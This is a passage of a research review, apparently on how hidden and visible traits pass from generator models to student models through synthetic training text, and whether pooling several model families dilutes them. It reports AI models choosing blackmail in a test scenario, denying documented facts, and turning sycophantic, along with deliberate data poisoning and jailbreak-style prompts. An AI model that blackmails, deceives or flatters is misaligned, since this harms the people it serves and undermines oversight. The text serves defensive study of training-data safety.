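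They calculated the generator's vector by subtracting its average activations under a neutral prompt from those under the cat prompt. To test whether the vector was responsible for the transfer, they removed it from the generator but kept the cat prompt, and students trained on the resulting numbers no longer acquired the preference. When they added the vector and left out the prompt, students did acquire the preference. Undoing the shift that training had produced along the matching direction in the student removed more than half of the effect. The vector also helped to predict which animal preferences would transfer. Steering could not induce a preference for four of the 16 animals they tested in Qwen, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

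The account explains how a student can pick up a preference for cats from training on numbers. A steering vector that makes the generator talk about cats also has many small side effects on unrelated text, such as slightly changing which numbers come next. The filter removes the talk of cats but not these side effects. A student with the same base can reproduce them by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference. A student from another family represents cats differently, so its vector for favouring cats has different side effects, and learning that vector wouldn't help it predict the generator's numbers.

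Blank and colleagues checked this prediction with ten traits. Steering a model towards a trait usually made it better at predicting numbers that the same model had written under that trait. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, but steering two OLMo models with a common base made both better at predicting each other's text. Steering OLMo also didn't help it predict Qwen's unfiltered text, where the trait could appear in the words. This fits the prediction less well, because if the obvious effect of a vector is common to all models, steering should have helped at least a little.

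A single vector can't be the full explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on letter counting, and it reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best student. On strings with more matching letters than the training examples had, the student's accuracy was 11.1% and the vector's was 0%. Blank and colleagues don't claim to explain all of subliminal learning. They also thought that language models needed a particular class of training algorithm to show the effect, but Feng and colleagues and the Pythia experiments have since contradicted this.

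The important part of the account for mixing is that side effects differ between networks, which could be true even if a trait requires more than one vector. The account predicts weak transfer between families instead of none, because separately trained models may still represent some things similarly. This fits the Llama student's few percent better than a strict requirement for shared weights does.

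### From number lists to stories

When the teacher and student share a base model, traits can pass through more than numbers. Blank and colleagues found the effect with code, and with instructions paraphrased by a Llama model with a preference for tigers. Dubiński and colleagues still used numbers, but passed on more worrying traits than a favourite animal. Students learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, and to cheat at chess. The chess students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Stories written by a student's own base may also pass on traits, although none of these experiments used stories.

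The results between families carry over less well to stories, because a generator can express a great deal of meaning in a story and almost none in numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer across models becomes possible when the generator answers a broad range of questions. The letter-counting test found no transfer between models in prose, but it used one skill and one pair of models, and a counting skill may affect answers about other subjects in fewer ways than a preference or a value would.

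Stories also supply much more text than most of these experiments used. Ten thousand number lists come to perhaps half a million tokens, if each list takes about 50. Anthropic's 12,000 stories came to about 30 million tokens, which is closer to the roughly 50 million in the million lists that gave the Llama student its small preference for cats. The comparison is rough because a token of fiction may carry more or less of a hidden signal than a token of numbers. Still, the failures at 10,000 lists are no reassurance about a corpus of 30 million tokens.

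The traits also differ. In the number experiments, a prompt or special training gives the generator one strong preference, and the student's task never varies. A model asked for a story has only mild tendencies from its ordinary training. These might be too weak to pass on, or the student might learn them more thoroughly than a planted preference for owls because they are present in every story. The usual method compares a generator that has the trait with the same generator without it, so it can't measure these tendencies.

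None of these experiments pooled numbers from several families, so they don't test mixing. But they give developers a reason to check which base model each generator comes from before pooling its stories. If four models write equal shares and one has the same base model as the student, that quarter of the corpus is the most likely to carry a hidden imprint. Adding stories from three unrelated models dilutes any such imprint but doesn't remove it.

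## What passes between families anyway?

The number lists seem to contain what Anthropic calls "model-specific patterns rather than generally meaningful content", but a story is nearly all meaningful content. The generator chooses the subject, the adjectives for each character, who turns out to be right and what gets rewarded in the end. Any student model that can read English can learn from those choices.

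A leaning too faint to notice in any one story could still reach the student. Suppose each story pushes the student in a random direction, and the generator's leaning adds a push a hundredth as large that always points the same way. Over 12,000 stories, the random pushes partly cancel and add up to about 110 (√12,000) times the size of one random push. The small pushes don't cancel, so they add up to 120 times that size. Real training is not a simple sum, but the arithmetic shows how a faint leaning could matter. With number lists, whether a push points towards the trait depends on the particular network. In prose, every model associates village festivals with a love of tradition, so the pushes should point towards the trait in students from any family.

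### Style and judgement

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of what student models pick up from ordinary prose. They had a Llama 2 model and a Mixtral model answer the 52,000 Alpaca prompts, then trained students from both families on the answers. Although the prompts were neutral, some students began writing answers more than twice as long, and the variety of their vocabulary changed by up to 16%. Students changed more when trained on answers from the other family than on answers from their own model.

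The students also picked up some of their teachers' preferences. Shimabucoro and colleagues showed pairs of models the same two answers and counted how often they preferred the same one. After a Llama 2 student trained on Mixtral's answers, its agreement with Mixtral rose by as much as 13.2%. Students' preference for answers from the family that had written their training data also rose, by 2 to 4 percentage points across families. The student's base model still influenced its preferences more than the new data did.

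However, the students also changed in ways that did not match their generators. Mixtral's answers averaged 148 tokens before training and 290 after it learned from Llama 2, although Llama 2's own answers averaged only 196. On tests of social bias, some students moved away from their generator's score. An experimenter who checks the student only for the generator's quirks could therefore miss part of the imprint.

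Shimabucoro and colleagues also compared using one source model with using five. With one source, Llama 2 wrote ten candidate answers to each prompt. With five, Llama 2, Mixtral, Gemma, Aya and Command R+ wrote one candidate each. The researchers either picked a candidate at random or selected the one that scored best on the property they wanted.

| Property | Student | Before | One source, random | Five sources, random | One source, selected | Five sources, selected |
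|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Llama 2 | 196 | 184 | 344 | 211 | 326 |
| | Mixtral | 148 | 290 | 303 | 313 | 321 |
| Lexical diversity | Llama 2 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 53.8 | 72.9 | 60.9 |
| | Mixtral | 55.5 | 67.7 | 55.9 | 79.4 | 64.2 |
| Toxicity | Llama 2 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 50.7 | 42.7 |
| | Mixtral | 65.2 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 43.2 | 42.5 |

The random columns are the closest to pooled training, and there five sources produced a less varied vocabulary than one. This doesn't contradict Schaffelder and Gatt, who measured how predictable a student's writing was, but adding families won't improve every kind of variety. Selection had a large effect on toxicity, while the number of sources made little difference. The single source offered twice as many candidates, so the selected figures for lexical diversity are not a fair comparison. When the five models wrote two candidates each,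 the Llama 2 student's gain rose from 8% to 34%, slightly more than the 29% from one source.

When a program can score a property, choosing among drafts may do more than adding model families, but how a story treats disobedience is much harder to score than its word count.

### Dispositions nobody planted

Length and vocabulary are fairly shallow traits. More recent experiments have found that dispositions can also pass from one model family to another through ordinary answers, including dispositions the model that wrote them already had from its own training.

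In an informal research post, *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) trained student models on generator models' answers to 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. One generator was a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. A small Llama model denied about 1% of these facts before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterwards. Conmy had already removed the only four answers that a classifier found on sensitive Chinese topics. He reports that later work points to more general political content as a possible cause.

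Another generator, Gemma 4, chose blackmail almost every time in a version of the scenario that Anthropic had used on Claude. After training on Gemma's answers, a Nemotron student's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. A different Nemotron model trained on much the same kind of text did not learn the letter-counting skill described earlier. These results fit the idea that dispositions transfer between families more easily than skills, but two experiments with different generators and students can't establish it.

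Conmy found that Gemma's blackmail did not pass to a Qwen base model, but he could not convincingly explain why. Google's Gemma 3, which tends to sound distressed when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, did pass some of this distress to a Qwen student. The effect was mild, averaging less than 1 on a scale of 0 to 10. Conmy checked whether the student sounded distressed only because it had learned to identify as Gemma. When he removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google, the student stopped identifying as Gemma but sounded just as distressed.

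He also trained adapters instead of whole networks, which may have made the effects larger. Feng and colleagues found that models trained with adapters pick up planted preferences from ordinary answers more strongly than fully fine-tuned models do. A developer who adds stories during midtraining would normally update all the weights.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, another informal post from 2026, describes a test that varied the generator and kept the prompts fixed. The researchers trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or the two models behind Olmo's original training answers wrote to 10,000 prompts. They measured blackmail and a quirk they call date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026. For both traits, the student's score tended to follow the generator's, though students showed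 less date confusion and more blackmail than their generators. A third trait, negative emotion, depended more on the prompts than on which model answered them.

Google DeepMind then mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's at random, which comes close to pooled training with two sources. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers, as the averaging argument predicts. Blackmail rose faster and appeared at a smaller share. It increased even when Gemini's answers were used for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts. Those 89 all came from a safety collection, and Gemini or Olmo had refused each one. Diluting a generator's answers may therefore weaken one of its traits in proportion but barely affect another.

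Deliberately planted traits also pass between families through prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, a study of deliberate tampering with training data, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the traits transferred regardless of which model wrote the data and which learned from it.

A model can even bias a dataset it did not write. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports a test with preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. A small OLMo model helped select existing pairs to promote a target trait. Training on the selected pairs made that model more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the target, and had the same effect on four unrelated student models, including a Llama and a Qwen model. Story pipelines often have a model choose which drafts to keep. If one model chooses among drafts from five families, its preferences could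 affect the whole corpus, though the effect would presumably be weaker if it isn't selecting for a particular trait.

These experiments all used answers to questions and instructions, not stories. Fiction could pass on more of a model's traits. Google DeepMind's researchers think Gemini blackmails because it readily takes on roles, and they found that the 540 prompts where a model role-played accounted for much of the trait. Role-play was about 5% of their data, whereas a story corpus consists entirely of characters acting out parts.

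### What in the text carries the trait?

If a student model from another family can learn a preference from text, the text should contain some trace of it that doesn't depend on the network. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for such traces in datasets generated by models with a planted preference, such as one for the United Kingdom or Catholicism. The datasets no longer mentioned the preference explicitly.

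They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtracted the embedding of an ordinary model's answer to the same prompt and averaged the differences over the dataset. Then they listed the 20 terms in a large vocabulary whose embeddings were closest to that average. When the ordinary answers came from an unbiased copy of the same generator, the list included a term related to the true preference 97% of the time, and a term related to any given wrong one 7% of the time. When the ordinary answers came from two other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 with the generator known and 0.46 with it unknown.

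The trace is spread across the dataset as a whole, and a reader might find nothing odd in any one answer. It also involves more than how often certain words appear, since embeddings that take context into account worked better than averages over single words.

The same preference appeared in different vocabulary depending on the generator. A preference for the United Kingdom brought GPT-4.1's answers closer to "telly" and "bloke", Gemma's to "antiques" and "vintage", and Qwen's to "enjoy" and "celebrate". For Catholicism, the nearest words were "compassion" and "dignity" for GPT-4.1, "spiritual" for Gemma, and "should" and "must" for Qwen. Pooling text from these models would dilute each one's vocabulary but not a preference they all shared, because the student's training data would still contain it in different words.

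The method could help with a mixed story corpus. Nobody has a copy of Claude without Claude's ordinary habits, so a developer can't subtract them directly. But when several families write from the same brief, a developer can compare each family's stories with the others' instead. The lower scores with an unknown generator give some idea of how much accuracy this substitute would lose. Any habit that all the families share would also cancel out in the subtraction.

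Jürß and Liò also describe limits to the method. The nearest terms often point only to a broad category, and the method confused Ronald Reagan with Stalin. It detects a subject but not the text's attitude towards it, so stories in favour of obedience and stories against it could look alike. Each dataset had a single planted preference throughout, whereas a model family has many natural habits, which may appear in only some stories.

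Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which human readers and language models could often identify the preference just by reading the data. Conmy suggests that a filter for London might miss references to rain or to fish and chips. These are ordinary associations, which would explain why a student model from any family can learn from them.

### What changing families does and doesn't block

Switching to a different model family therefore blocks much of the hidden imprint but little of the visible one, because the visible imprint depends on meanings that nearly all language models learn from human writing. Faint leanings spread across the corpus count as part of the visible imprint, even if no single story reveals them, because a reader can understand how the cues relate to the trait.

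Controlled experiments with number lists support the first half of this claim, but the second half rests largely on informal posts. Blackmail did not pass from Gemma to the Qwen base model, which shows that a visible trait can also fail to pass between families. Nobody has compared how much of the same trait passes between the same two models through numbers and through stories.

This distinction weakens one argument for mixing. A developer worried only about hidden imprints could avoid most of the problem with a single generator that has an unrelated base. The case for several families depends mainly on the visible imprint, the habits of each family that any student can learn.

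### Can a developer filter out the visible part?

If readers can find a leaning in the text, removing the stories that show it seems simpler than adding more generators, and this works when the leaning has a narrow source. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made a model give misaligned answers 19% of the time. A language model asked to pick out the bad examples found 97% of them, and removing those cut the rate to zero. Removing half the data at random only reduced it to 14%.

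Broad habits were much harder to remove. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an OLMo model on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including a liberal lean, a tendency to present both sides and a fondness for telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples by apparent influence, removed the top 10% and trained again. With the exception of refusing harmful requests, the habits mostly declined no more than when a random 10% was removed. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet the model kept using the phrase. Even deleting every bold marker from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers that used bold.

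The favoured explanation is that the student already had these habits. OLMo had seen a lot of assistant-like text during midtraining, and fine-tuning may only have brought that character out. Training only on coding problems also produced the liberal lean and the both-sides answers. Filtering worked somewhat better on an earlier version of the model, from before midtraining. Part of what looks like a generator's imprint may therefore come from the student's earlier training, and mixing generators would not remove that part either. A control student trained on unrelated text would help distinguish the generator's influence from the student's existing habits.

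Even when a trait comes from the generator, deleting related examples may not remove it from the student. Conmy removed the 844 role-playing examples from Gemma's 20,000 answers, and the Nemotron student's blackmail rate stayed at 26%. When he kept the prompts but replaced Gemma's answers with those of a Qwen model that rarely blackmails, the rate fell to 9%. Google DeepMind found the same pattern for role-play and blackmail, and for date-related prompts and date confusion. Stricter filtering didn't help with Gemma's distress. Removing about twice as many answers lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63, within the variation between training runs.

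One likely reason is that deletion leaves a gap. Without examples of how to behave in a role-play, the student extrapolates from the rest of Gemma's answers, which may contain milder forms of the same tendency. A replacement gives it a different example to follow. The insult experiment in *Story Imprinting* had a similar gap. Conmy found that additions can work too. When he added 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest Gemma model, the Llama student's rate of denial fell to about 5%. With Qwen's answers to the same questions, it rose to 48%.

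These replacements are a targeted form of mixing, and they suggest that how a developer divides the stories matters as well as the number of families. If Claude writes all the shutdown stories and Gemini writes all the stories about secrets, the student trains on only one family's habits in each situation, whereas having both families write both kinds would give it competing examples. A developer who knows that one family handles shutdown badly could give more of those stories to another, but the right category may be hard to find. Few people would have thought to look for blackmail in role-play. The replacement family also brings its own habits to the stories where the student has most to learn.

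## How many generators would be needed?

If a developer has several families write every kind of story, arithmetic can suggest how many families to use. The calculations estimate how quickly a habit weakens as families are added, how much of the benefit is lost when the families resemble each other, and what changes if the student can tell them apart. They rest on simple assumptions rather than measurements, and the experiments that come closest to testing them used number lists and answers to questions, not stories.

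### Counting shares

Suppose one generator ends 40% of its stories with a reconciliation, and every other generator does so in 5%. If k generators write equal shares, the habit appears in 5% + 35%/k of the corpus. That is 22.5% with two generators, 13.75% with four and 9.4% with eight. Going from one generator to two removes 17.5 percentage points, while going from four to eight removes only about 4. Getting within one point of the other generators' rate would take 35 generators. If every generator ends 40% of its stories this way, adding more of them doesn't lower the corpus's rate.

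Mixing also doesn't reduce the total number of quirks. Suppose each of eight generators has its own favourite ending, which it uses 40% of the time and the others each use 5% of the time. In a corpus by one generator, the rates of the eight endings add up to 75% (40% plus seven times 5%). They also add up to 75% in a corpus with equal shares from all eight, but there each ending has a rate of about 9.4%, so all eight are moderately common and none is dominant.

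A developer who picked one of eight generators at random would have a one-in-eight chance of a corpus with the reconciliation habit at a rate of 40%, and a seven-in-eight chance of one with a rate of 5%. The average is again 9.4%. Mixing therefore protects against an unlucky choice of generator but does not lower the average rate. A developer who can identify the generator with the habit does better by dropping it, which lowers the rate to 5%.

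A low share may still be enough to teach the habit. The student in the insult experiment described earlier learned its trait from fewer than 2% of its stories.

### When families err in the same direction

Some traits are a matter of degree, such as how readily an AI character obeys. One family might make its characters too deferential and another too stubborn, and a mixture could then come closer to the brief than either does alone. Let a family's error be its distance from what the brief asks for. Assume that every family's error has the same variance, σ², and that r is the correlation between the errors of any two families. When r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and when r is 1 all families err identically. The average error of k families then has the variance

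σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If the generators' errors were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/k. So k partly similar generators do only as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) unrelated ones, a number called the *effective number of generators*.

| Generators | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
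| No limit | no limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The effective number of families cannot exceed 1/r, because averaging shrinks only the part of each family's error that is its own. The part that all families share, which has variance rσ², stays the same.

At r = 0.2, it takes six generators to reach an effective number of three and sixteen to reach four. At r = 0.5, no number of generators reaches an effective number of two. Beyond about five families, a developer would usually gain more by finding a less similar family than by adding another typical one. The effective number also makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the typical error falls only with the square root of that number. Five generators at r = 0.2 still leave 60% of one generator's typical error, and at r = 0.8 they leave 92%.

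Adding a model closely related to one already in the mix can slightly reduce the effective number of generators. Tice and colleagues' six generators included two Olmo models. Suppose those two had errors correlated at 0.9 and every other pair had errors correlated at 0.2. With equal shares, the six would count as 2.7 generators, just below the 2.8 for five families with one model each, because Olmo would supply a third of the text. Unequal shares also lower the count. If one family writes 70% of the stories and three others write 10% each, the four count as only 1.9 generators even when their errors are uncorrelated.

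To estimate r, a developer needs a standard from outside the models. If every family writes endings that reward honesty, comparing the families will show perfect agreement and no error. Stories that people wrote from the same brief could reveal the error the families share. The correlation probably also differs between traits, since families could choose different names and still agree about what a good AI system does.

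### Can the student tell who wrote a story?

Both calculations treat the pooled corpus as a single blended source, but the student may not learn it that way. A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so if a story's opening reveals which model family wrote it, the student can predict the rest better by learning each family's habits separately.

Evidence for one author over another builds up token by token, and researchers measure it in nats, units of the natural logarithm. Suppose each token adds 0.05 nats on average, so a typical token is about 5% more likely under the true author than under a rival. After 100 tokens the expected log-odds are 5, so the odds are about 148 to 1 and the student can be 99% certain. With four equally likely authors, it can still be about 98% certain. Anthropic's stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, so a student could identify the author after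 the first 4% of such a story.

The assumed 0.05 nats is probably too low. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a Qwen model instructed to love an animal wrote lists of numbers. The same model predicted those lists with an average loss of 0.410 nats under the original instructions and 0.516 under its default ones. If those losses are per token, as is usual, each token carried about 0.11 nats of evidence about the instructions, even though the text was all numbers and the comparison was between one model under two prompts.

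For different families, Schaffelder and Gatt's measurements of perplexity provide a rougher guide. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text more easily. A small Llama model had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers and 2.60 on those of other families, a gap of about 0.7 nats per token. If the other models predict their own answers as well as Llama predicts its own, a student might need only about eight tokens to reach log-odds of 5. Stories from a common brief might be harder to tell apart, but even a tenth of that gap would exceed 0.05 nats per token.

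So pooled training may preserve several imprints side by side. In the corpus by four generators, 13.75% of the stories end in reconciliation. A student that writes like the whole corpus would have the same overall rate, but reconciliation could end 40% of the stories that begin like the first generator's and 5% of the rest. A test that averaged over many prompts would give 13.75% and would not show that one kind of opening brings back the first generator's full rate.

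There is some evidence that a student ties an imprint to its context. The researchers who measured the losses above also added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing. The students then picked up the animal preference much more strongly, including two Llama models that had shown little effect before. Their paper also cites work by Nief and colleagues in which changing the system prompt between training and testing removed the effect. An imprint from stories might likewise weaken when the student answers a user instead of writing fiction, but the intended lesson could weaken for the same reason.

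A developer could have one model family begin each story and another finish it, so that the opening would no longer predict whose habits come next. But the student might learn to detect where the writer changes, and the second writer would have to keep the first one's characters consistent.

### Replacing a generator instead of diluting it

For hidden imprints, replacing one generator can do more than adding many. Suppose four families write 3,000 stories each, and only one shares the student's base model. Splitting the same 12,000 stories among eight families would cut that family's share to 1,500, and cutting it to 120, or 1% of the corpus, would take 100 generators. Replacing that family with an unrelated one would cut its share to zero without adding any generators.

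This assumes that a hidden imprint barely passes between different bases. The number experiments mostly support that, although some Pythia students picked up preferences from models with different weights. The developer also has to know which base each generator comes from, and companies don't always disclose it.

Replacement is less effective against the visible imprint, because the new family brings visible habits of its own. It helps when the old family has a known fault and the new one doesn't, as when Conmy replaced Gemma's role-playing answers with Qwen's. Mixing is more useful against faults that nobody has identified. A developer can also combine the two methods by first excluding every generator that shares the student's base and then dividing the stories among the rest.

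### Diluting a planted trait

The share calculation predicts how often a habit appears in the corpus, but the student won't necessarily show the habit in the same proportion. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* tested this with number lists from a Qwen2.5 generator prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The researchers kept each training set at 10,000 examples and replaced a varying fraction with neutral lists. Some of these were random numbers, and others came from the same model without the animal prompt. They then trained three Qwen students on each mixture.

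With both kinds of neutral data, the students' preference generally grew with the share of biased lists. The eagle students were an exception because of the habit of answering "Qwen" described earlier. The phrase "begins to increase", used to describe the preference at certain levels of dilution, suggests an onset rather than a straight line. But the researchers plotted the curves without reporting a threshold or a test for one, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the response is linear.

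A gradual change inside the student could look like a threshold in its answers. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, training on a full set of biased numbers raised the preference for cats from 2% to 68%. If each biased list adds equally to the log-odds of answering "cat", a set with half as many biased lists would produce a preference of 17%, and a set with a quarter as many would produce 6%. If the preference instead rose linearly with the share of biased lists, the figures would be 35% and 18%. Under the log-odds assumption, dilution would therefore weaken the bias more than proportionally.

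Under the same model, a stronger imprint would take more generators to dilute. If the full set pushed the log-odds twice as far, the student would name cats 99.5% of the time, and still 68% of the time after the set was diluted to half. The first few added generators might then seem to do nothing. This might partly explain why, in Google DeepMind's mixtures, it took a smaller share of Gemini's answers to produce blackmail than to produce date confusion, but that is only a guess.

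Three features of the experiment limit what it can say about mixing families:

- The total stayed at 10,000, so the number of biased lists fell along with their share. A developer who adds other families' stories to an existing set, without removing any, lowers the share but keeps the number the same.
- The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best on undiluted data and did not tune it again for each mixture. Better settings might reveal a preference at lower shares.
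- The neutral lists carried no other planted preference. Stories from other families bring their own habits, which might compete with the first family's or reinforce them.

The same experiment offers a way to check a mixture before training on it. The researchers' method, SALVE, searches for a prompt that helps the original model predict a dataset. If the prompt names cats, the dataset probably carries a preference for cats. In the diluted datasets, the prompts began to name the animal at about the same shares at which the students began to prefer it.

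SALVE would be less reliable on stories. It searches for a single prompt, which may capture only the strongest influence in a mixed corpus. The researchers suggest dividing such data into parts and finding a prompt for each, and a developer could easily divide stories by generator. But a model family's ordinary habits don't come from a prompt, and SALVE did much worse when the preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt, identifying the animal in only 22 of 108 runs.

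### Combining several traits

In a real mixture, every family contributes its own habits, so it matters how traits interact. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave one Qwen generator two favourite colours and had it write 10,000 lists of numbers. They repeated this for 100 pairs of colours and trained a new Qwen student on each set of lists. The control student trained on lists from a generator whose prompt said that it loved two colours but didn't name them. For each named colour, Zhao and Zhong measured how much more likely the student was than the control to give it as its favourite, again in nats, where a gain of 1 means about 2.7 times as likely.

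Half of the pairs were "aligned", meaning the two colour prompts shifted the generator's activations in similar directions. The other half were "opposed". If opposed traits cancelled each other out, both gains should have been close to zero.

| Result | Aligned pairs | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two colours' gains | 3.0 nats | 5.4 nats |
| Both colours above the control | 44% | 34% |
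| One above, one below | 22% | 58% |
| Both below | 34% | 8% |

Among opposed pairs, one colour usually gained and the other lost. These results suggest that if a developer mixes a family whose characters are overly obedient with one whose characters are overly defiant, one tendency could dominate in the student instead of the two balancing out, and the developer could not tell which from the shares. The prompt gave both colours equal emphasis, but the colour it named first did better in about two-thirds of the pairs.

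Zhao and Zhong also built longer lists of preferences in a few selected cases. The table shows the gain for the first preference as they added others to the prompt.

| First preference | Added in order | Alone | With one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | wolf, bird, tiger | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Lion | shark, squid, tiger | 5.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Red | scarlet, crimson, vermilion | 8.8 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
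| Red | cerulean, azure, vermilion | 8.8 | 5.1 | −1.3 | 0.8 |

Adding a preference for sharks removed the lion's gain completely, while adding scarlet made red's gain larger than it was alone. If the gain were proportional to the trait's share, a second preference would have cut the lion's gain to 2.7, and further ones would have reduced it steadily. The exact numbers are uncertain because each comes from one training run and the control student changed with the length of the list. For red, switching from the three-colour control to the four-colour one shifted the baseline by 2.5 nats, more than some of the effects in the table.

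Unlike in pooled training, one generator in these runs had all the preferences, so every list could reflect all of them. When separate families write separate stories, a student can learn each family's habits in its own context, and the habits may never compete. Zhao and Zhong's generators and students also shared a base model, so their results concern hidden imprints of the kind that hardly passes between families.

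Their experiments with single traits suggest another problem with counting generators, because a student often gained more on a related trait than on the planted one. This happened in 56% of 900 comparisons across colours, animals and cities. For example, after training on numbers from a generator with a planted preference for vermilion, a student gained 0.2 nats for vermilion, 6.2 for scarlet and 10.9 for red. These were gains in probability, so the trait that gained most wasn't always the student's most likely answer.

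If stories work in a similar way, families with different habits could still push a student towards the same trait. One family's stories might end quarrels with an apology, another's with a shared meal and a third's with a wise elder's verdict. Counting endings would show three separate habits, each diluted to a third, but all three could teach the student that conflict always ends in harmony. The families' errors would then be more correlated than their different endings suggest, so the effective number of generators would be lower.

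### One source against four

Schaffelder and Gatt's comparison of one Llama source with four families is a more realistic test because different families generated the text. For the four-source sets, they randomly split about 13,500 prompts equally among Llama and the three other families. They repeated the comparison with small, medium and large generators, and trained students of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

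The design compares one source with four and nothing in between, so it can't show where the benefit levels off. With four sources, the predictability of the 8-billion-parameter student's writing moved only 8% of the way from the result of training on Llama's answers to the result of training on human answers. The larger student moved between 9% and 20% of the way, depending on the size of the generators. Four sources also preserved more variety in vocabulary than one did, but made no significant difference to variety in meaning. Variety in meaning may matter more for stories, since the same plot can be told in different words.

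Schaffelder and Gatt also tested whether students favoured their own family's writing. They had each student choose between pairs of news summaries, then compared the average score it gave Llama's summaries with the score it gave the others. They calculated a similar figure for preferring model-written summaries to human-written ones, and for both figures zero means no preference.

| Student and generators | Llama over others: before | One source | Four sources | Machine over human: before | One source | Four sources |
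|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, small | 0.258 | 0.193 | 0.159 | 0.558 | 0.368 | 0.309 |
| 70B, small | 0.238 | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.620 | 0.598 | 0.488 |
| 70B, medium | 0.238 | 0.179 | 0.126 | 0.620 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| 70B, large | 0.238 | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.620 | 0.613 | 0.613 |

With medium and large generators, the results fit the share calculation. The preference for Llama was lower with four sources, only one of which was Llama. The preference for machine writing hardly changed, as the calculation predicts when all four sources are machines. But with small generators both preferences fell, so the pattern isn't consistent across sizes. Training on Llama's own answers also reduced the preference for Llama, so the score doesn't depend only on how much of Llama's text a student has seen.

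The safety results give a reason not to keep adding strong generators. Schaffelder and Gatt sent the students harmful requests, some wrapped in prompts designed to get past safeguards, and looked for answers that were both harmful and well written. With small generators, the students trained on a single source were especially likely to produce such answers. As the generators got larger, the 70-billion-parameter students trained on four sources accounted for more of these answers. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models from different families may each follow a coherent safety policy, but that these policies conflict when a student learns from all of them.

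That explanation is untested. The number of families varied along with their style and safety training, and Schaffelder and Gatt say that they can't separate these influences. A Llama model also graded the answers, and the training data was not designed to teach good behaviour. Stories about well-behaved AI might reinforce a student model's refusals instead of weakening them. But if families disagree about when an AI system should refuse, a fifth or sixth could add another conflicting lesson while barely raising the effective number of generators.

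## Can a student learn only what the generators agree on?

Pooled training weakens each family's habits but still exposes the student to all of them. *Consensus distillation* trains the student on new text that keeps only what several separately trained models support. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) found that this removed planted faults much more thoroughly than pooling did. However, they tested it on short answers, and it is less suited to stories.

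The developer keeps each source's data separate and fine-tunes one copy of the student's base model on each dataset. For a story corpus, one copy would train on Claude's stories, another on Gemini's, and so on. These copies, the *source models*, then jointly generate a new response to every original prompt. At each step, every source model predicts the next token from the same prompt and text so far, a rule combines their probabilities, and the program draws a token from the result. Finally, the developer trains the student, a fresh copy of the base model, on the new responses and not on the original data.

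The developer has to know which source supplied each example, but not which sources are faulty or how. The method assumes that more sources teach the intended lesson than teach any one fault.

### Two rules for agreement

Let pᵢ(v) be the probability that source model i gives to token v after the text so far, and p₀(v) the probability that the original base model gives it. The *minimum rule* scores each token by the lowest probability that any source model gives it:

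s(v) = minᵢ pᵢ(v).

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns them into probabilities. The *base-relative rule* uses the changes that fine-tuning made, dᵢ(v) = pᵢ(v) − p₀(v), and then rescales in the same way:

- s(v) = p₀(v) + minᵢ dᵢ(v) if every source model raised the token's probability, which keeps the smallest increase;
- s(v) = p₀(v) + maxᵢ dᵢ(v) if every source model lowered it, which keeps the smallest decrease;
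- s(v) = p₀(v) in all other cases.

Narang and colleagues prove a lemma about a gentler method, in which a penalty keeps the student's predictions close to those of every source model. The penalty pulls the student towards either the arithmetic or the geometric mean of the source models' probabilities, depending on how it measures closeness. Suppose the base model gives the word "festival" a probability of 10%, one source model raises this to 20%, and the other keeps it at 10%. The last column assumes that the first source model lowered the probability of every other word in proportion.

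| Rule | Score, as a multiple of the base probability | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.5 | 15% |
| Geometric mean | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| Minimum | 1 | 11.1% |
| Base-relative | 1 | 10% |

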